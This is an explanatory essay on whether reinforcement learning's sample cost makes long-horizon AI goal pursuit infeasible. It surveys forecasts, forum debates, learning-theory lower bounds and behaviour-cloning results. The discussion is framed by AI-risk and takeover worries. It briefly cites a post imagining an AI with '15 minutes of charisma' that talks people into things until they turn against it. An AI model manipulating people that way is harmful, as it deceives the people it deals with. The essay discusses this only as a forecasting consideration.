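# Pretrained Knowledge and In-Context Planning as Ways Around the Sample Cost of Reinforcement Learning

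## Learning from reward, learning from text, and the argument between them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains computer systems by trial and error. A system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Developers used RL to train AlphaGo, the program that beat world champions at Go, and they use it for part of the training of today's AI models. RL can require enormous numbers of trials, especially when reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. Some people therefore doubt that AI systems will soon become good at pursuing long-term goals. The usual reply is that an agent built on a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing before it receives its first reward, and can plan in words while it acts.

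### Learning from reward

In a hypothetical text adventure game, the player starts in a room with several cabinets. One cabinet holds the key to a chest, and the chest holds a sword. The door leads to a dungeon where a monster kills anyone who comes unarmed. The player earns one point for killing the monster and nothing for anything else.

An agent, here the program that plays the game, repeatedly receives a description of the room, picks an action, and gets back a new description and a reward, which is nearly always zero. When the attempt (an *episode*) ends, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, which the algorithm adjusts by changing its numerical weights. In an essay on long-term goals and whether AI will take over the world, Barak and Edelman use chess programs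 to show that a policy aimed at long-term reward may make moves that look wrong in the short term, such as giving up a queen to help win the game. Picking up a key is a milder example, since it uses a turn and brings no reward until much later.

The *horizon*, written H, is the number of successive decisions in one attempt. In a game, for example, the shortest way to win might take eight decisions: go to the cabinet, open it, take the key, go to the chest, unlock it, take the sword, go through the door, strike. If the game offers ten actions at every step and only one is right, a player choosing at random wins on average once in 10^8 attempts. With sixteen steps, the figure is once in 10^16. Most real games are easier because they allow detours and let a player undo mistakes. But RL *from scratch* (also *tabula rasa* RL) starts from nearly the same position as the random player, with a randomly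 initialised policy and no knowledge of keys or chests. A method's *sample complexity* is the number of trials it needs to reach a stated level of performance.

The algorithm can't tell from a single win which actions led to it. The winning attempt may run to forty actions, including useless ones such as looking into an empty cabinet and chatting with a guard, and the algorithm receives only one point for the whole sequence. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*.

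### Learning from text

A language model starts from a different kind of data. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of human text. The result is called a *base model*. It has never been rewarded for opening chests, but people have written a great deal about locked chests, and a model that predicts such writing well must assign a high probability to "take the key" once the chest turns out to be locked.

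A model's *prior* is what it already knows or tends to do before any reward arrives, and *coverage* is how much probability that prior gives to good action sequences. To use invented numbers again, a model that gives the right action a probability of one half at each of the eight steps succeeds in one attempt in 256 on average, so RL has successes to reinforce within an afternoon.

A more direct way to borrow human skill is *behaviour cloning*. Someone records an expert playing, and the policy learns to predict the expert's next action from the current situation, without using any reward. The method's known weakness is that errors compound. When the policy's mistakes lead it into situations the expert never faced, the recordings don't show it what to do, and it strays further. Developers of language models use a version of behaviour cloning when they fine-tune a base model on worked examples.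 This fine-tuning is part of *post-training*, which covers all training after text prediction, including RL.

The remaining terms concern run time, when the weights stay fixed. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *In-context planning* is the use of such text to work out a course of action, such as finding a key, using it to get a weapon, and then entering the dungeon. A *scaffold* is the program around the model. In the adventure game, it might keep a list of the cabinets already searched, split the game into subtasks, check that the sword is in the inventory, and send the model back to retry a failed step.

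METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "horizon" in a different sense that is easy to confuse with H. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. This does not convert directly to H, because an hour of human work may take an agent ten decisions or ten thousand.

### The hardness argument

The argument for doubt fits into three lines.

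1. To become competent at tasks with long horizons, an AI system must learn them through reward.
2. Learning such tasks through reward takes an infeasible number of trials.
3. So AI systems capable of pursuing long-term goals are unlikely, or far off.

Theorems support the second line, at least for worst cases. The third is about *goal pursuit*, which means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and adjusting them when circumstances change so as to still reach it. Goal pursuit is different from both competence over a long task and optimal behaviour. An agent might win the adventure game every time by a clumsy route, which is competent but not optimal. It might also win by a memorised recipe that fails as soon as someone moves the key, which shows little goal pursuit. Whether the conclusion still holds once these are distinguished is a separate question from whether the premises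 are true.

The fullest statement of the argument is in *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, by a commenter on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk. The commenter, who rejects the argument, writes that one "might naively argue" that a longer horizon spreads the same reward over more states and possibilities, so longer tasks must be strictly harder than shorter ones. If this were true, it would be good for safety. A system at human level on short tasks would "fall apart" on long ones as its errors accumulated, and much better short-term performance would serve as a warning before any system could have a major impact on the world.

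Other writers hold parts of the argument. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological anchors, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified the second premise. The report forecasts "transformative AI", which she defined on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. One input to the forecast was the "effective horizon length", defined in a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, roughly the time a person would take to process the same material.

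A model that predicts text gets feedback after about one subjective second. If feedback arrives only after an hour of activity, each useful data point takes 3,600 times as much processing, and training compute rises in proportion if the number of data points stays the same. Cotra thought a longer horizon would delay capable AI but not put it out of reach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

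*The Scale Problem in AI*, a 2022 LessWrong post, concerns the length of training episodes rather than the number of trials. If developers train an agent's world model only on fifteen-second recordings, it may learn how objects collide, but it will probably not learn to predict how people organise in long-term politics. The post argues that humans have an advantage because evolution shaped them over spans longer than a lifetime. An AI stuck at a scale of fifteen minutes would have "15 minutes of charisma", meaning that it could talk people into things, but they would eventually notice and turn against it. The post does not predict a permanent ceiling, because it expects the workable timescale to lengthen as developers train on longer episodes.

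The neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards doubts that current AI systems can handle long-term credit assignment. In the interview excerpts published as *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, he says they can't connect an action with an outcome felt a month later. He also recalls Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which random exploration constantly gets the player killed. Researchers at Uber succeeded with a method that kept the progress already made and explored onward from there. The interviewer cautions that Richards did not offer credit assignment as evidence that powerful AI is hard to train.

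A related, more recent argument focuses on the sample cost of learning new tasks, and task length plays only a small part in it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel observes that AI companies pay for a supply chain of environments in which models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets, while people do not need to practice with every piece of software they might one day use. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this practice is pointless, and if they will not, human-level AI is not imminent.

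### Objections to the premises

A critic challenged the step from "longer" to "harder" early on, in the comments under *The Scale Problem in AI*, calling it "a thin reed on which to rely" because time is also a resource. An agent with more time can delegate, guess and check, or recover from an error. The post's writer largely conceded, replying that the point deserved attention but that nobody should count on it. Another commenter defended the step, arguing that a longer plan is more likely to meet a recession or some other rare shock. Short episodes seldom contain one, so an agent trained on them might need very heavy training before its skill carried over to long plans. The critic answered that a model trained on centuries of market records has data on more crashes than any living trader has seen.

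The same critic's longer comment, *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, gives examples. A chess grandmaster can lose a game at bullet speed that they would win at a normal pace. An executive who is poor at judging individual candidates can still build a good team over time by replacing bad hires. One can also imagine a very large language model running a company by email, skilfully imitating great executives, while a robot still fails to fetch coffee. The reason would be that people have written vast amounts about corporate strategy and almost nothing about the low-level physics of carrying a cup.

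The commenter's best evidence is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 through RL. Its training looked ahead by about one minute, yet it learned to accept the losses of fighting a monster called Roshan to get an item that becomes useful perhaps twenty or thirty minutes later. This is evidence against a tight link between the timescale of training and the timescale of behaviour. It doesn't show that the learning took little training, so it doesn't weaken the second premise.

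The first premise is easier to dispute. One reader of the Richards interview agreed with him that RL algorithms mostly cannot do long-term credit assignment from scratch, but denied that powerful AI needs this ability. People or other AI systems can tell the agent which of its actions were useful. Trainers can judge the agent's reasoning instead of waiting for the outcome. Or a model trained on a hard enough prediction task may pick up the way humans plan, which does not depend on trial and error. People learn to plan a career without first living through many of them. These suggestions came from a discussion thread and were not backed by experiments.

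The critic of *The Scale Problem in AI* made a similar point with a toy problem called the n-chain, in which an agent must take n steps along a line before it gets any reward. A standard RL agent mostly follows its current habit and occasionally tries a random move. If the habit points the wrong way and the agent departs from it one time in ten, a chain of ten steps requires ten departures in a row, which happen at best once in ten billion attempts. Nearly all the difficulty is in exploration. The critic thought that an agent with a recording of an expert could probably solve the problem without a single episode of its own, since a walk along a line is not hard to model or plan.

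Cotra later revised her view in this direction. She had originally thought that transformative systems might need to master hard new skills efficiently, and that training for this would take episodes about as long as a human needs to learn such a skill. This had raised her estimate of the effective horizon to several subjective hours. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she reported little evidence that this kind of training required less compute than she had thought, but she no longer believed that the first transformative systems need it. Automating most machine-learning research might be enough, and coding models with short training horizons might manage that, partly because so much code exists and partly because code shows most of the reasoning that went into it.

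She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaled-up language models would be enough, with RL fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data used in pretraining. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) records the change in her median date. Her revised view of the horizon was only part of the reason for the ten-year shift, which also reflected other changes, such as cheaper computation than she had assumed. She still held that long horizons make training more demanding, but no longer that training must use them.

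### Priors, and thinking as an action

Shunyu Yao, an AI researcher who has worked on language agents since 2019, gives the history behind this reply in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides RL into three components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For decades researchers worked on the algorithm and started essentially every experiment from scratch. OpenAI then turned to environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of games for RL, and began projects to turn the internet and the computer desktop into games as well. Agents trained with RL went on to master Dota and the control of robotic hands, but they never came close to operating a computer or navigating the web, and an agent that worked in one domain did not carry over to another. Yao argues that the missing component was the priors, which came from text prediction, a process unrelated to RL.

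In his own first attempt, in 2019, Yao used fine-tuning and RL to make GPT-2, an early language model, play text games. He describes the resulting system, CALM, as the first agent built on a pretrained language model. It needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not transfer to new ones, so the text prior did little to reduce the amount of RL training needed. Yao found this odd because people play a new game far better from the first minute.

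Yao traced the difference to the available actions. CALM could only issue commands to the game, such as opening chest 3 with key 1. A person can also think that the dungeon is dangerous, that no weapon is in sight, that perhaps one of the locked chests holds one, and that chest 3 is in cabinet 2, so that is the place to start. Yao proposed counting such thoughts as actions. They are unusual actions because they don't change the world outside the agent and the number of possible thoughts is unlimited.

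By the standards of classical RL, letting an agent think is a terrible idea, and Yao uses a puzzle to explain why. One of two boxes contains a million dollars, so someone who picks at random can expect $500,000. Adding n empty boxes lowers the expectation to $1,000,000/(n + 2), which approaches zero as n grows. Thoughts are like the empty boxes, and each one also uses up a step, so an agent that thinks has a longer horizon as well as more options. Yao answers that the agent has seen these boxes before, in all kinds of games, and that opening them prepares it to choose the right box in the current game. He summarizes this as "language generalizes through reasoning in agents" and admits that he has not fully made sense of it.

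The calculation assumes a random choice, but a pretrained model gives most of its probability to the few thoughts that fit the situation, so it rarely produces the others. It is harder to explain why writing a thought should help. A plausible mechanism is that the thought becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next action. Once that text includes "the chest is locked, so find a key", searching the cabinets becomes a likelier continuation. Researchers can test this by letting the same model play with and without its thoughts. Comparing CALM with later agents cannot replace that test, because the later agents both reasoned in words and ran on much stronger language models.

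Yao even suggests that if an agent has the right prior and its actions include reasoning, the RL algorithm may be the most trivial part. He is less optimistic about learning over time, where he describes the same gap as Patel. Yao notes that a Google engineer gets better at a codebase by working in it, while a coding agent solves one issue after another in the same codebase without gaining that familiarity.

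Some of the planning that is supposed to spare an agent the many trials RL requires is itself learned through RL. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes RL on automatically checkable problems, such as mathematics and code puzzles, as the major new stage of training that year. During this training, models developed strategies that look like reasoning, including breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back over their work.

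An agent that completes the key-and-chest game today may have learned what a key is from pretraining, how to phrase commands from imitation, and to check its inventory from RL, while a scaffold may supply its list of searched cabinets. The dispute is over how much each contributes and which still helps when a task takes eight thousand steps instead of eight.

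## What the theorems about learning from scratch prove

The second premise of the hardness argument is that learning a long task through reward takes an infeasible number of trials. This is partly a mathematical claim, and theorists have worked on it since the early 1990s. They have proved it for some classes of environment and disproved it for others, and the length of the task is a poor predictor of whether it holds.

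Most of the theorems concern the episodic *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent observes its current state but is not given the probabilities in advance.

The *value* of a policy is the average total reward it collects per episode. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is within ε of the best possible value. For example, if the total reward in an episode is at most one point and ε is 0.1, an ε-optimal policy collects on average at most 0.1 points less per episode than the best policy. An upper bound is a number of episodes that is enough for some algorithm to find an ε-optimal policy with high probability. A lower bound is the minimum number of episodes that any algorithm must be given to do this.

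### The combination lock

Suppose an agent must open a lock with a twenty-digit code. In each episode it enters twenty digits and receives one point if all of them are right and nothing otherwise. A random sequence opens the lock with probability 10^-20, so an agent guessing at random a billion times per second would need about three thousand years on average.

A cleverer search strategy barely helps. The combination holds about 66 bits of information (20 × log2 10), as much as the answers to 66 yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely. But a failed attempt eliminates only one of 10^20 sequences, which provides around 10^-20 of a bit. An agent that never repeats a sequence halves the expected number of attempts, to 5 × 10^19. No algorithm can do better, because until the lock opens, every untried sequence is equally likely to be correct.

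Kakade's PhD thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), gives a version of this example adapted from Thrun (1992). An agent starts at one end of a row of states, the goal is at the other end, and only one of three actions leads forward. If the horizon is just long enough to cross the row, exactly one sequence of actions reaches the goal, and a random agent is equally likely to produce every sequence.

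Kakade uses the row to show a weakness of *policy-gradient* methods, which estimate what small change to a policy would raise its reward. If every attempt has ended with zero reward, the estimate is zero. That is close to the correct size, since a small change to a random policy would hardly raise its reward, but it gives the algorithm no direction in which to change the policy. Kakade adds that exploring with another policy does not solve the problem, because the estimator has to reweight that policy's experience to match the agent's own policy, and the weights would have to be exponentially large.

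The same method can get stuck even without a long sequence of actions. Another of Kakade's examples has two states, and in each the agent can stay or cross to the other. Staying gives a reward in both states, but a larger one in the second. An agent that begins mostly in the first state gets most of its experience there, so the algorithm makes staying there more likely, and the agent visits the better state even less often. In Kakade's calculation, average reward reached an extremely flat plateau below the level the agent could have achieved.

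### A lock that shows its state

Now suppose the agent can see how many digits it has got right so far, and a wrong digit sends it back to the beginning. Langford's encyclopedia entry *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of environment a key-lock MDP. An agent that picks digits at random still opens the lock once in 10^20 episodes.

An agent that keeps a table does far better. At the first position it tries 0, then 1, and so on, until a digit moves it forward. It records that digit in the table, uses it in every later episode, and starts on the second position. It fails at most nine times at each position, because the tenth digit must then be right. So it opens the lock within 181 episodes, and in 91 on average. The combination still holds 66 bits, but the agent now learns about 0.7 of a bit per episode on average.

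Langford gives the general results. In some MDPs, exploring by occasional random moves, as the n-chain agent does, takes on the order of A^S exploratory steps. An algorithm called E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) needs on the order of S^2 × A. It builds a model of the environment from its observations, then solves the model to decide whether to collect reward or visit a part it has not yet learned. Delayed Q-learning needs about S × A, though its step count rises faster than E3's with the horizon and the required accuracy. No algorithm can improve on S × A in general, because a policy is a table with an entry for each state and action.

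The lock has 21 states (counting the open lock) and ten actions, so S × A is 210 and S^2 × A is 4,410, before the factors for accuracy and horizon. Random exploration would need on the order of 10^21 steps. RL from scratch can therefore solve a long lock if it explores systematically and the agent can see its progress. Random exploration cannot solve it even then, and no method of learning from scratch can when progress is hidden.

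### The cost of length

Langford's figures leave out how the cost depends on the horizon. In *Open Problem* (2018), Jiang and Agarwal noted that people in the field regard long horizons as very challenging, yet the best upper bounds of the time depended on the horizon only superficially. They suspected that technical assumptions had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether anyone could prove a lower bound that grows with the horizon without those assumptions.

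*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) explains that theorists usually limit the reward at each step to 1/H, so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. This rules out the lock, which gives its entire reward of 1 at the end. Jiang and Agarwal wanted to limit only the total, which allows a fair comparison between short and long tasks and includes tasks in which reward is rare. Under this weaker assumption, the guarantees of several standard algorithms worsened by a factor of H^2. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of samples needed must grow polynomially with H, even when the number of states and actions is fixed.

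Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020. According to Li and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of episodes needed is at most a polynomial in S, A and 1/ε, multiplied by log³ H. Lengthening the episode a thousandfold, from 20 steps to 20,000, multiplies log³ H by about 36.

The proof depends on reusing experience. With 21 states, ten actions and twenty steps, there are 10^420 possible policies, counting those that act differently at different times, and an agent that tested them one by one would never finish. But all of them act in the same environment. If the agent once took action 7 in state 12 and saw what happened, that observation helps to evaluate every policy that ever takes that action there. The number of samples needed to evaluate a collection of policies therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size.

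The number of samples needed depends on the horizon H because small errors in the agent's estimated probabilities add up over a long episode. The proof uses a grid of possible environments to generate candidate policies, and the grid must be finer when H is larger to ensure that they include a good one. A finer grid produces more candidates, but the number of samples needed again grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

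Li and colleagues then removed the dependence on H altogether. Their algorithm needs the same number of episodes for twenty steps as for twenty billion, and with that many episodes it can estimate the value of every policy, including those that change their behaviour over time. However, the number of episodes includes a factor of (SA)^O(S), which is exponential in the number of states. For an environment the size of the lock, with the unspecified constant in the exponent set to one, that factor is 210^21, or more than 10^48. Trying every combination would take 28 orders of magnitude fewer episodes, so the algorithm is of no practical use.

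Later work reduced the amount of experience needed. The newest result, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), bounds *regret*, the total reward an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. Up to logarithmic factors in quantities other than H, its algorithm's regret is at most √(SAK) + S^8A^3. The first term matches the lower bound for *contextual bandits*, problems in which each episode consists of a single decision. Once K is large enough for this term to dominate, learning to make a long chain of decisions in a small, unchanging environment takes about as many episodes as learning to make a single decision.

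It is not obvious how to remove H completely, because the right action can depend on how much time remains. Li and colleagues give an example with two states. Staying in the first earns a reward of 1/H per step, and leaving it earns a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards, so the best policy stays until the last step and then leaves. An agent has to judge each state correctly for every possible amount of remaining time, and checking all H cases separately reintroduces log H.

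Zhou and colleagues avoid this by noticing that, when rewards are never negative, extra time cannot make a state worth less. Suppose one rounds every value down to the nearest tenth. As time runs out, a state's rounded value can drop at most ten times, so with 21 states the whole list of rounded values changes at most 210 times, however long the episode. (Simple rounding adds too much statistical noise for the full proof, which treats values close to the average separately.)

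In the second term of their bound, S^8A^3 is about 38 trillion for the lock's 21 states and ten actions. An agent cannot lose more than one point per episode anyway, so the bound adds no information for at least the first 38 trillion episodes. An actual algorithm might do much better than its guarantee.

These results are stated in episodes, and longer episodes contain more steps. Li and colleagues point out that the number of steps any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to H. So although the results seem encouraging for long-horizon learning, they are compatible with Cotra's calculation, in which training compute grows in proportion to the horizon.

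The bounds also hold S fixed while H grows. A game with twenty rooms does not become much harder to learn when the player can wander through them for a year. But a lock with forty positions has about twice as many states as one with twenty, and a software project that runs for a month keeps producing situations the programmer has never seen. Longer tasks of this kind are harder to learn because they have more states. The rules must also stay the same throughout the episode. If they can differ from step to step, each added step brings more unknowns, and Zhou and colleagues note that the cost must then, in general, grow roughly with the square root of H.

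### Environments too large for a table

A table needs a row for each state. If a text game describes each scene in a hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand, there are up to 10^400 possible descriptions. The agent will probably never see the same state twice, and a bound polynomial in S is too large to be useful.

Kakade's thesis reviews an algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng that chooses each move using a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states. It requires a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a sample outcome for any state and action the agent chooses. Before each move, the algorithm tries every action several times in the simulator, then every action from each resulting state, and so on up to the horizon. It uses this tree of possible futures to pick the best first action, makes the move, and builds a new tree. However, the size of the tree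 grows exponentially with the horizon. Even with no randomness, when one try per action is enough, ten actions and a horizon of twenty steps produce a tree with 10^20 branches.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng also proved that this exponential number of simulator calls is unavoidable in the worst case. If an algorithm can learn about its environment only through a simulator (a generative model), and must act near-optimally in every environment, however many states it has, then some environment requires it to call the simulator on the order of 2^H times, where H is the depth to which rewards still matter.

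The proof uses a binary tree of depth H, in which each action leads to the left or right branch. The reward is at one endpoint chosen at random, with no information along the way about which one. A tree of depth 66 has 7 × 10^19 endpoints, so this is the closed combination lock again, now as an MDP in which every partial sequence is its own state. The agent can see exactly where it is and may even jump to any point in the tree, but neither helps, because each state is new and only one has the reward.

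The natural remedy is to generalise, so that the agent learns about a state from experience in similar ones. The simplest form of such *function approximation* describes each state and action by d numbers, called features, such as whether the player has a sword and how far away the monster is. It predicts future reward as a weighted sum of these features. In ordinary prediction, about d examples are enough to find d weights, so one might hope that RL with good features would need about as few.

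*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang, 2020) showed that the number of attempts needed can still grow exponentially with the horizon, even when some weighted sum of the features predicts the best achievable future reward at every state to within a small error. This is possible because a space with a moderately large number of dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Each endpoint of the tree can therefore have a direction almost of its own, so what the agent learns at one endpoint carries over to hardly any other.

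*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2021) removed the small error and let the agent use a simulator. In environments with very many actions, the number of samples needed was still exponential in the smaller of d and H. These two theorems are the strongest theoretical support for the hardness argument because they apply to agents that already have a good way of describing their situation.

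Despite these results, theorists have found many additional conditions under which an agent using function approximation can learn from a manageable number of samples. The reading list of the *FOCS 2020 tutorial on the Theoretical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes proofs of efficient learning with linear function approximation and for a class of problems with "low Bellman rank", a measure of how complicated the errors in an agent's predictions can be. Some of the horizon results also extend to function approximation. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) cites several algorithms with linear function approximation whose sample requirements grow only logarithmically with the horizon. It also contains a proof that this dependence disappears when an agent learns from previously recorded data and has only a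 finite list of candidate models of its environment. It is usually hard to check whether a practical task meets any of these conditions.

### The assumptions behind the lower bounds

A lower bound of this sort means that for every algorithm, there is an environment in which it needs this many trials. It does not imply that some single environment is hard for every algorithm. Any particular lock can be opened on the first attempt by a program that has its twenty digits written in. The problem is hard because the agent must be able to open every lock in the class without knowing which one it faces.

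The worst-case theorems apply to more than unusual environments. The proof for the tree places the reward at random, so learning also takes many samples in the average tree, provided that every endpoint is equally likely to hold the reward. That condition stands in for the agent's prior, since it assumes that nothing the agent knows makes any endpoint more likely than the rest.

Particular environments can be much easier than the worst of their class, even for an agent that starts with no knowledge. In *When Simple Exploration Is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) note that many deep RL algorithms succeed surprisingly often using simple exploration methods with few formal guarantees. They give bounds for random exploration that depend on the properties of the individual problem, and these bounds can distinguish an easy maze from a combination lock of the same size.

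The lower bounds also assume that the agent learns about its environment only by acting in it or by querying a simulator. Kakade distinguishes two situations that RL research often treats with the same algorithms. In the first, the agent doesn't know the environment, and each sample gives it information it could not get otherwise. In the second, as in chess, Go or backgammon, the agent knows the rules completely but has not computed which moves are good. An algorithm may still play millions of simulated games, but only as a way to compute good moves. Kakade notes that if it could work them out directly from the rules, the number of samples would no longer matter.

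Most practical tasks lie between these two situations, and information can come from people as well as from trials. Kakade cites an autonomous helicopter developed by Bagnell and Schneider, who first had a human pilot fly it by remote control. They used recordings of the flights to model how the helicopter responds, then used the model to plan. Because the pilot was skilled, the recordings covered conditions that they could not otherwise have sampled. A lower bound for learning to fly by moving the controls at random would have been correct, but it would not have applied to their method.

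Partial knowledge can also reduce the number of trials an agent needs. Suppose an agent knows that its environment consists of separate variables and which variables affect which, so it knows, for example, that the position of the key has no influence on the health of the monster. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, an annotated list of results sorted by their assumptions, includes a 1999 proof by Kearns and Koller that exploration is feasible in this case, even though the number of combined states is exponential in the number of variables. According to the annotation, the agent still faces a planning problem that is "really hard", so some of the difficulty shifts from collecting trials to computation.

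The assumption of ignorance is accurate for some tasks. If a bank draws a twenty-digit code at random, an agent that has read everything ever written about locks still has 66 bits of uncertainty about the code. The key-and-chest game is different because its designer wanted people to be able to finish it, and so put the key and the sword where a player would think to look. For an agent that has read about such games, the endpoint is not random, so a theorem about the average tree can't be used to estimate how many attempts the agent will need.

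## What a pretrained prior changes in theory

How many attempts an agent with a prior needs depends on how much probability the prior gives to the right actions and whether that probability shrinks as the task gets longer. Recent theorems address both factors, for imitation and for RL that starts from a language model.

### The lock with a prior

The closed lock gives no sign of progress until every digit is right. If prior knowledge leads the agent to enter the right digit with probability 0.9 at each position, it enters a twenty-digit code correctly with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. It needs about eight attempts on average, whereas a random agent needs 10^20.

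With 200 digits, the probability falls to 0.9^200, and the average rises to about 1.4 billion attempts. This is far fewer than the random agent's 10^200, but the growth is still exponential. Each extra digit multiplies the random agent's attempts by 10 and the informed agent's by 1.11, so the latter double every six or seven digits. Raising the probability per digit to 0.99 cuts the average for 200 digits to about seven attempts, but a lock with 2,000 digits still takes more than 500 million.

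So a prior with a fixed accuracy per step only slows the exponential growth in sample cost as tasks get longer. To remove that growth, the accuracy has to rise with the length of the task. An error rate of one in ten per step is good enough for 20 steps, one in a hundred for 200, and one in a thousand for 2,000.

Only uncertain decisions count towards the length. If 180 of the 200 digits are printed on the door and the agent guesses each of the other 20 correctly with probability 0.9, it again needs about eight attempts. A long task of mostly obvious steps can therefore be easier than a short one full of hard choices.

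### Imitating an expert

Behaviour cloning might seem unable to provide accuracy that rises with length, because its errors compound. The classical bound expresses this worry as a formula. The learner has n recordings of an expert, each H steps long, and picks a policy from a set Π, the *policy class*. R is the most reward that one attempt can bring. The regret is the expert's average reward minus the imitator's, and it is at most on the order of

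R × H × log|Π| / n.

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and its logarithm measures how much evidence it takes to single one out. (Neural networks have continuously many settings, so theorists replace |Π| with other measures of size.)

The formula combines how often the imitator errs with how much reward an error can lose. The imitator picks the wrong action at no more than about log|Π|/n of the expert's steps. In the worst case, longer recordings don't lower this rate, because the steps within one recording depend on each other. Over H steps, the chance of at least one wrong action can be H times as large, and one wrong action can lose the entire reward R. If every step can earn a point (*dense* reward), R equals H and the regret grows with H². A 200-step task would then take a hundred times as many recordings as a 20-step task to stay within the same number of points of the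 expert.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic for the kind of cloning most people use. They analysed *log loss*, which penalises the policy by the logarithm of 1/p whenever it gave probability p to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the regret is at most on the order of

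R × log|Π| / n,

provided that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. The factor H has disappeared.

A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose the class contains a million policies, one of which is the expert's. Call a policy bad if it would depart from the expert at some point in more than one attempt out of ten. Each recording then has at least a 10% chance of exposing a given bad policy, so the chance that the policy matches all n recordings is at most 0.9^n. After 175 recordings, the chance that any bad policy still matches them all is below 1%, regardless of how many steps each recording contains.

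It also doesn't matter that the recordings show only situations the expert reached. Until its first departure, the imitator is in a situation the expert could have reached, so we can tell from the recordings how often the imitator will go wrong when it acts alone. After a departure it may stray further, but the calculation already counts that attempt as a failure.

This is what the lock required. A policy that completes nine attempts in ten without a departure has a per-step accuracy of about 0.995 if the attempts have 20 steps, and about 0.9995 if they have 200. The same 175 recordings are enough for either, because a small fault has more chances to appear in a longer recording.

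With dense reward, R again equals H, so the regret grows in proportion to H instead of H². Foster and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in general, even when choosing between only two policies. Having the expert watch the learner and name the right action in every situation it reaches doesn't help in general either, although researchers had long regarded this as the solution to compounding errors. This supervision can still help in particular cases, such as when the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a poor first move is easy to repair.

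The theorem saves a factor of H only if log|Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task. Sharing parameters across steps, as language models do, keeps it from growing. If every step needs its own rule, log|Π| is proportional to H and the saving disappears. This happens with a code of arbitrary digits, where knowing the first hundred doesn't help predict the next hundred.

The class must also contain the expert's policy. If even the best policy in the class picks the wrong action at a fraction ε of the expert's steps, the bound for the classical method gains an extra term R × H × ε, which is the same problem as in the 0.9 lock. Log loss avoids this only under the stricter condition that some policy in the class comes close to the expert over whole attempts. Human experts may not satisfy either condition. For example, a mechanic who writes up a repair had the engine in front of them, and a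 model that has only the text can't always reproduce choices that depended on what the mechanic saw.

Experts who vary their behaviour are harder to copy. In the worst case the regret is then on the order of R × √(log|Π|/n), so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. With R fixed, the bound still doesn't depend on H. But with dense reward the number of recordings needed grows with H² again, and Foster and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable unless every single action has only a small effect on the expert's prospects. Human text comes from many writers who would each continue the same sentence differently, so language models are probably closer to the case of varying experts than to the deterministic one.

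The experiments in the same paper meet the theory's conditions, and their results agree with its predictions. They use Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemies. In each, an expert network trained by RL supplied the recordings, and a freshly initialised network with the same architecture learned from them, which guaranteed that the class contained the expert. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the reward to keep its range the same. For a given number of recordings, the regret in Walker2d hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples.

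They had chosen these two because walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50. In another test, a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, and its regret did increase with length. The weights of the expert network also grew with length, which suggests that the longer task required a more complicated policy. A driving task with obstacles showed the same result, but more weakly. So the experiments support a claim about repeating a skill for longer, which is only part of what people mean by a long task.

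### Coverage

The imitation bounds concern a policy that must do nearly as well as the expert whenever it acts. A much weaker policy is enough if the agent can try many times and a program can recognise a success. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model produces N responses to a prompt and a checker keeps the best. A model that opens the twenty-digit lock 12% of the time is a poor imitator, but with N = 50, at least one attempt almost always succeeds.

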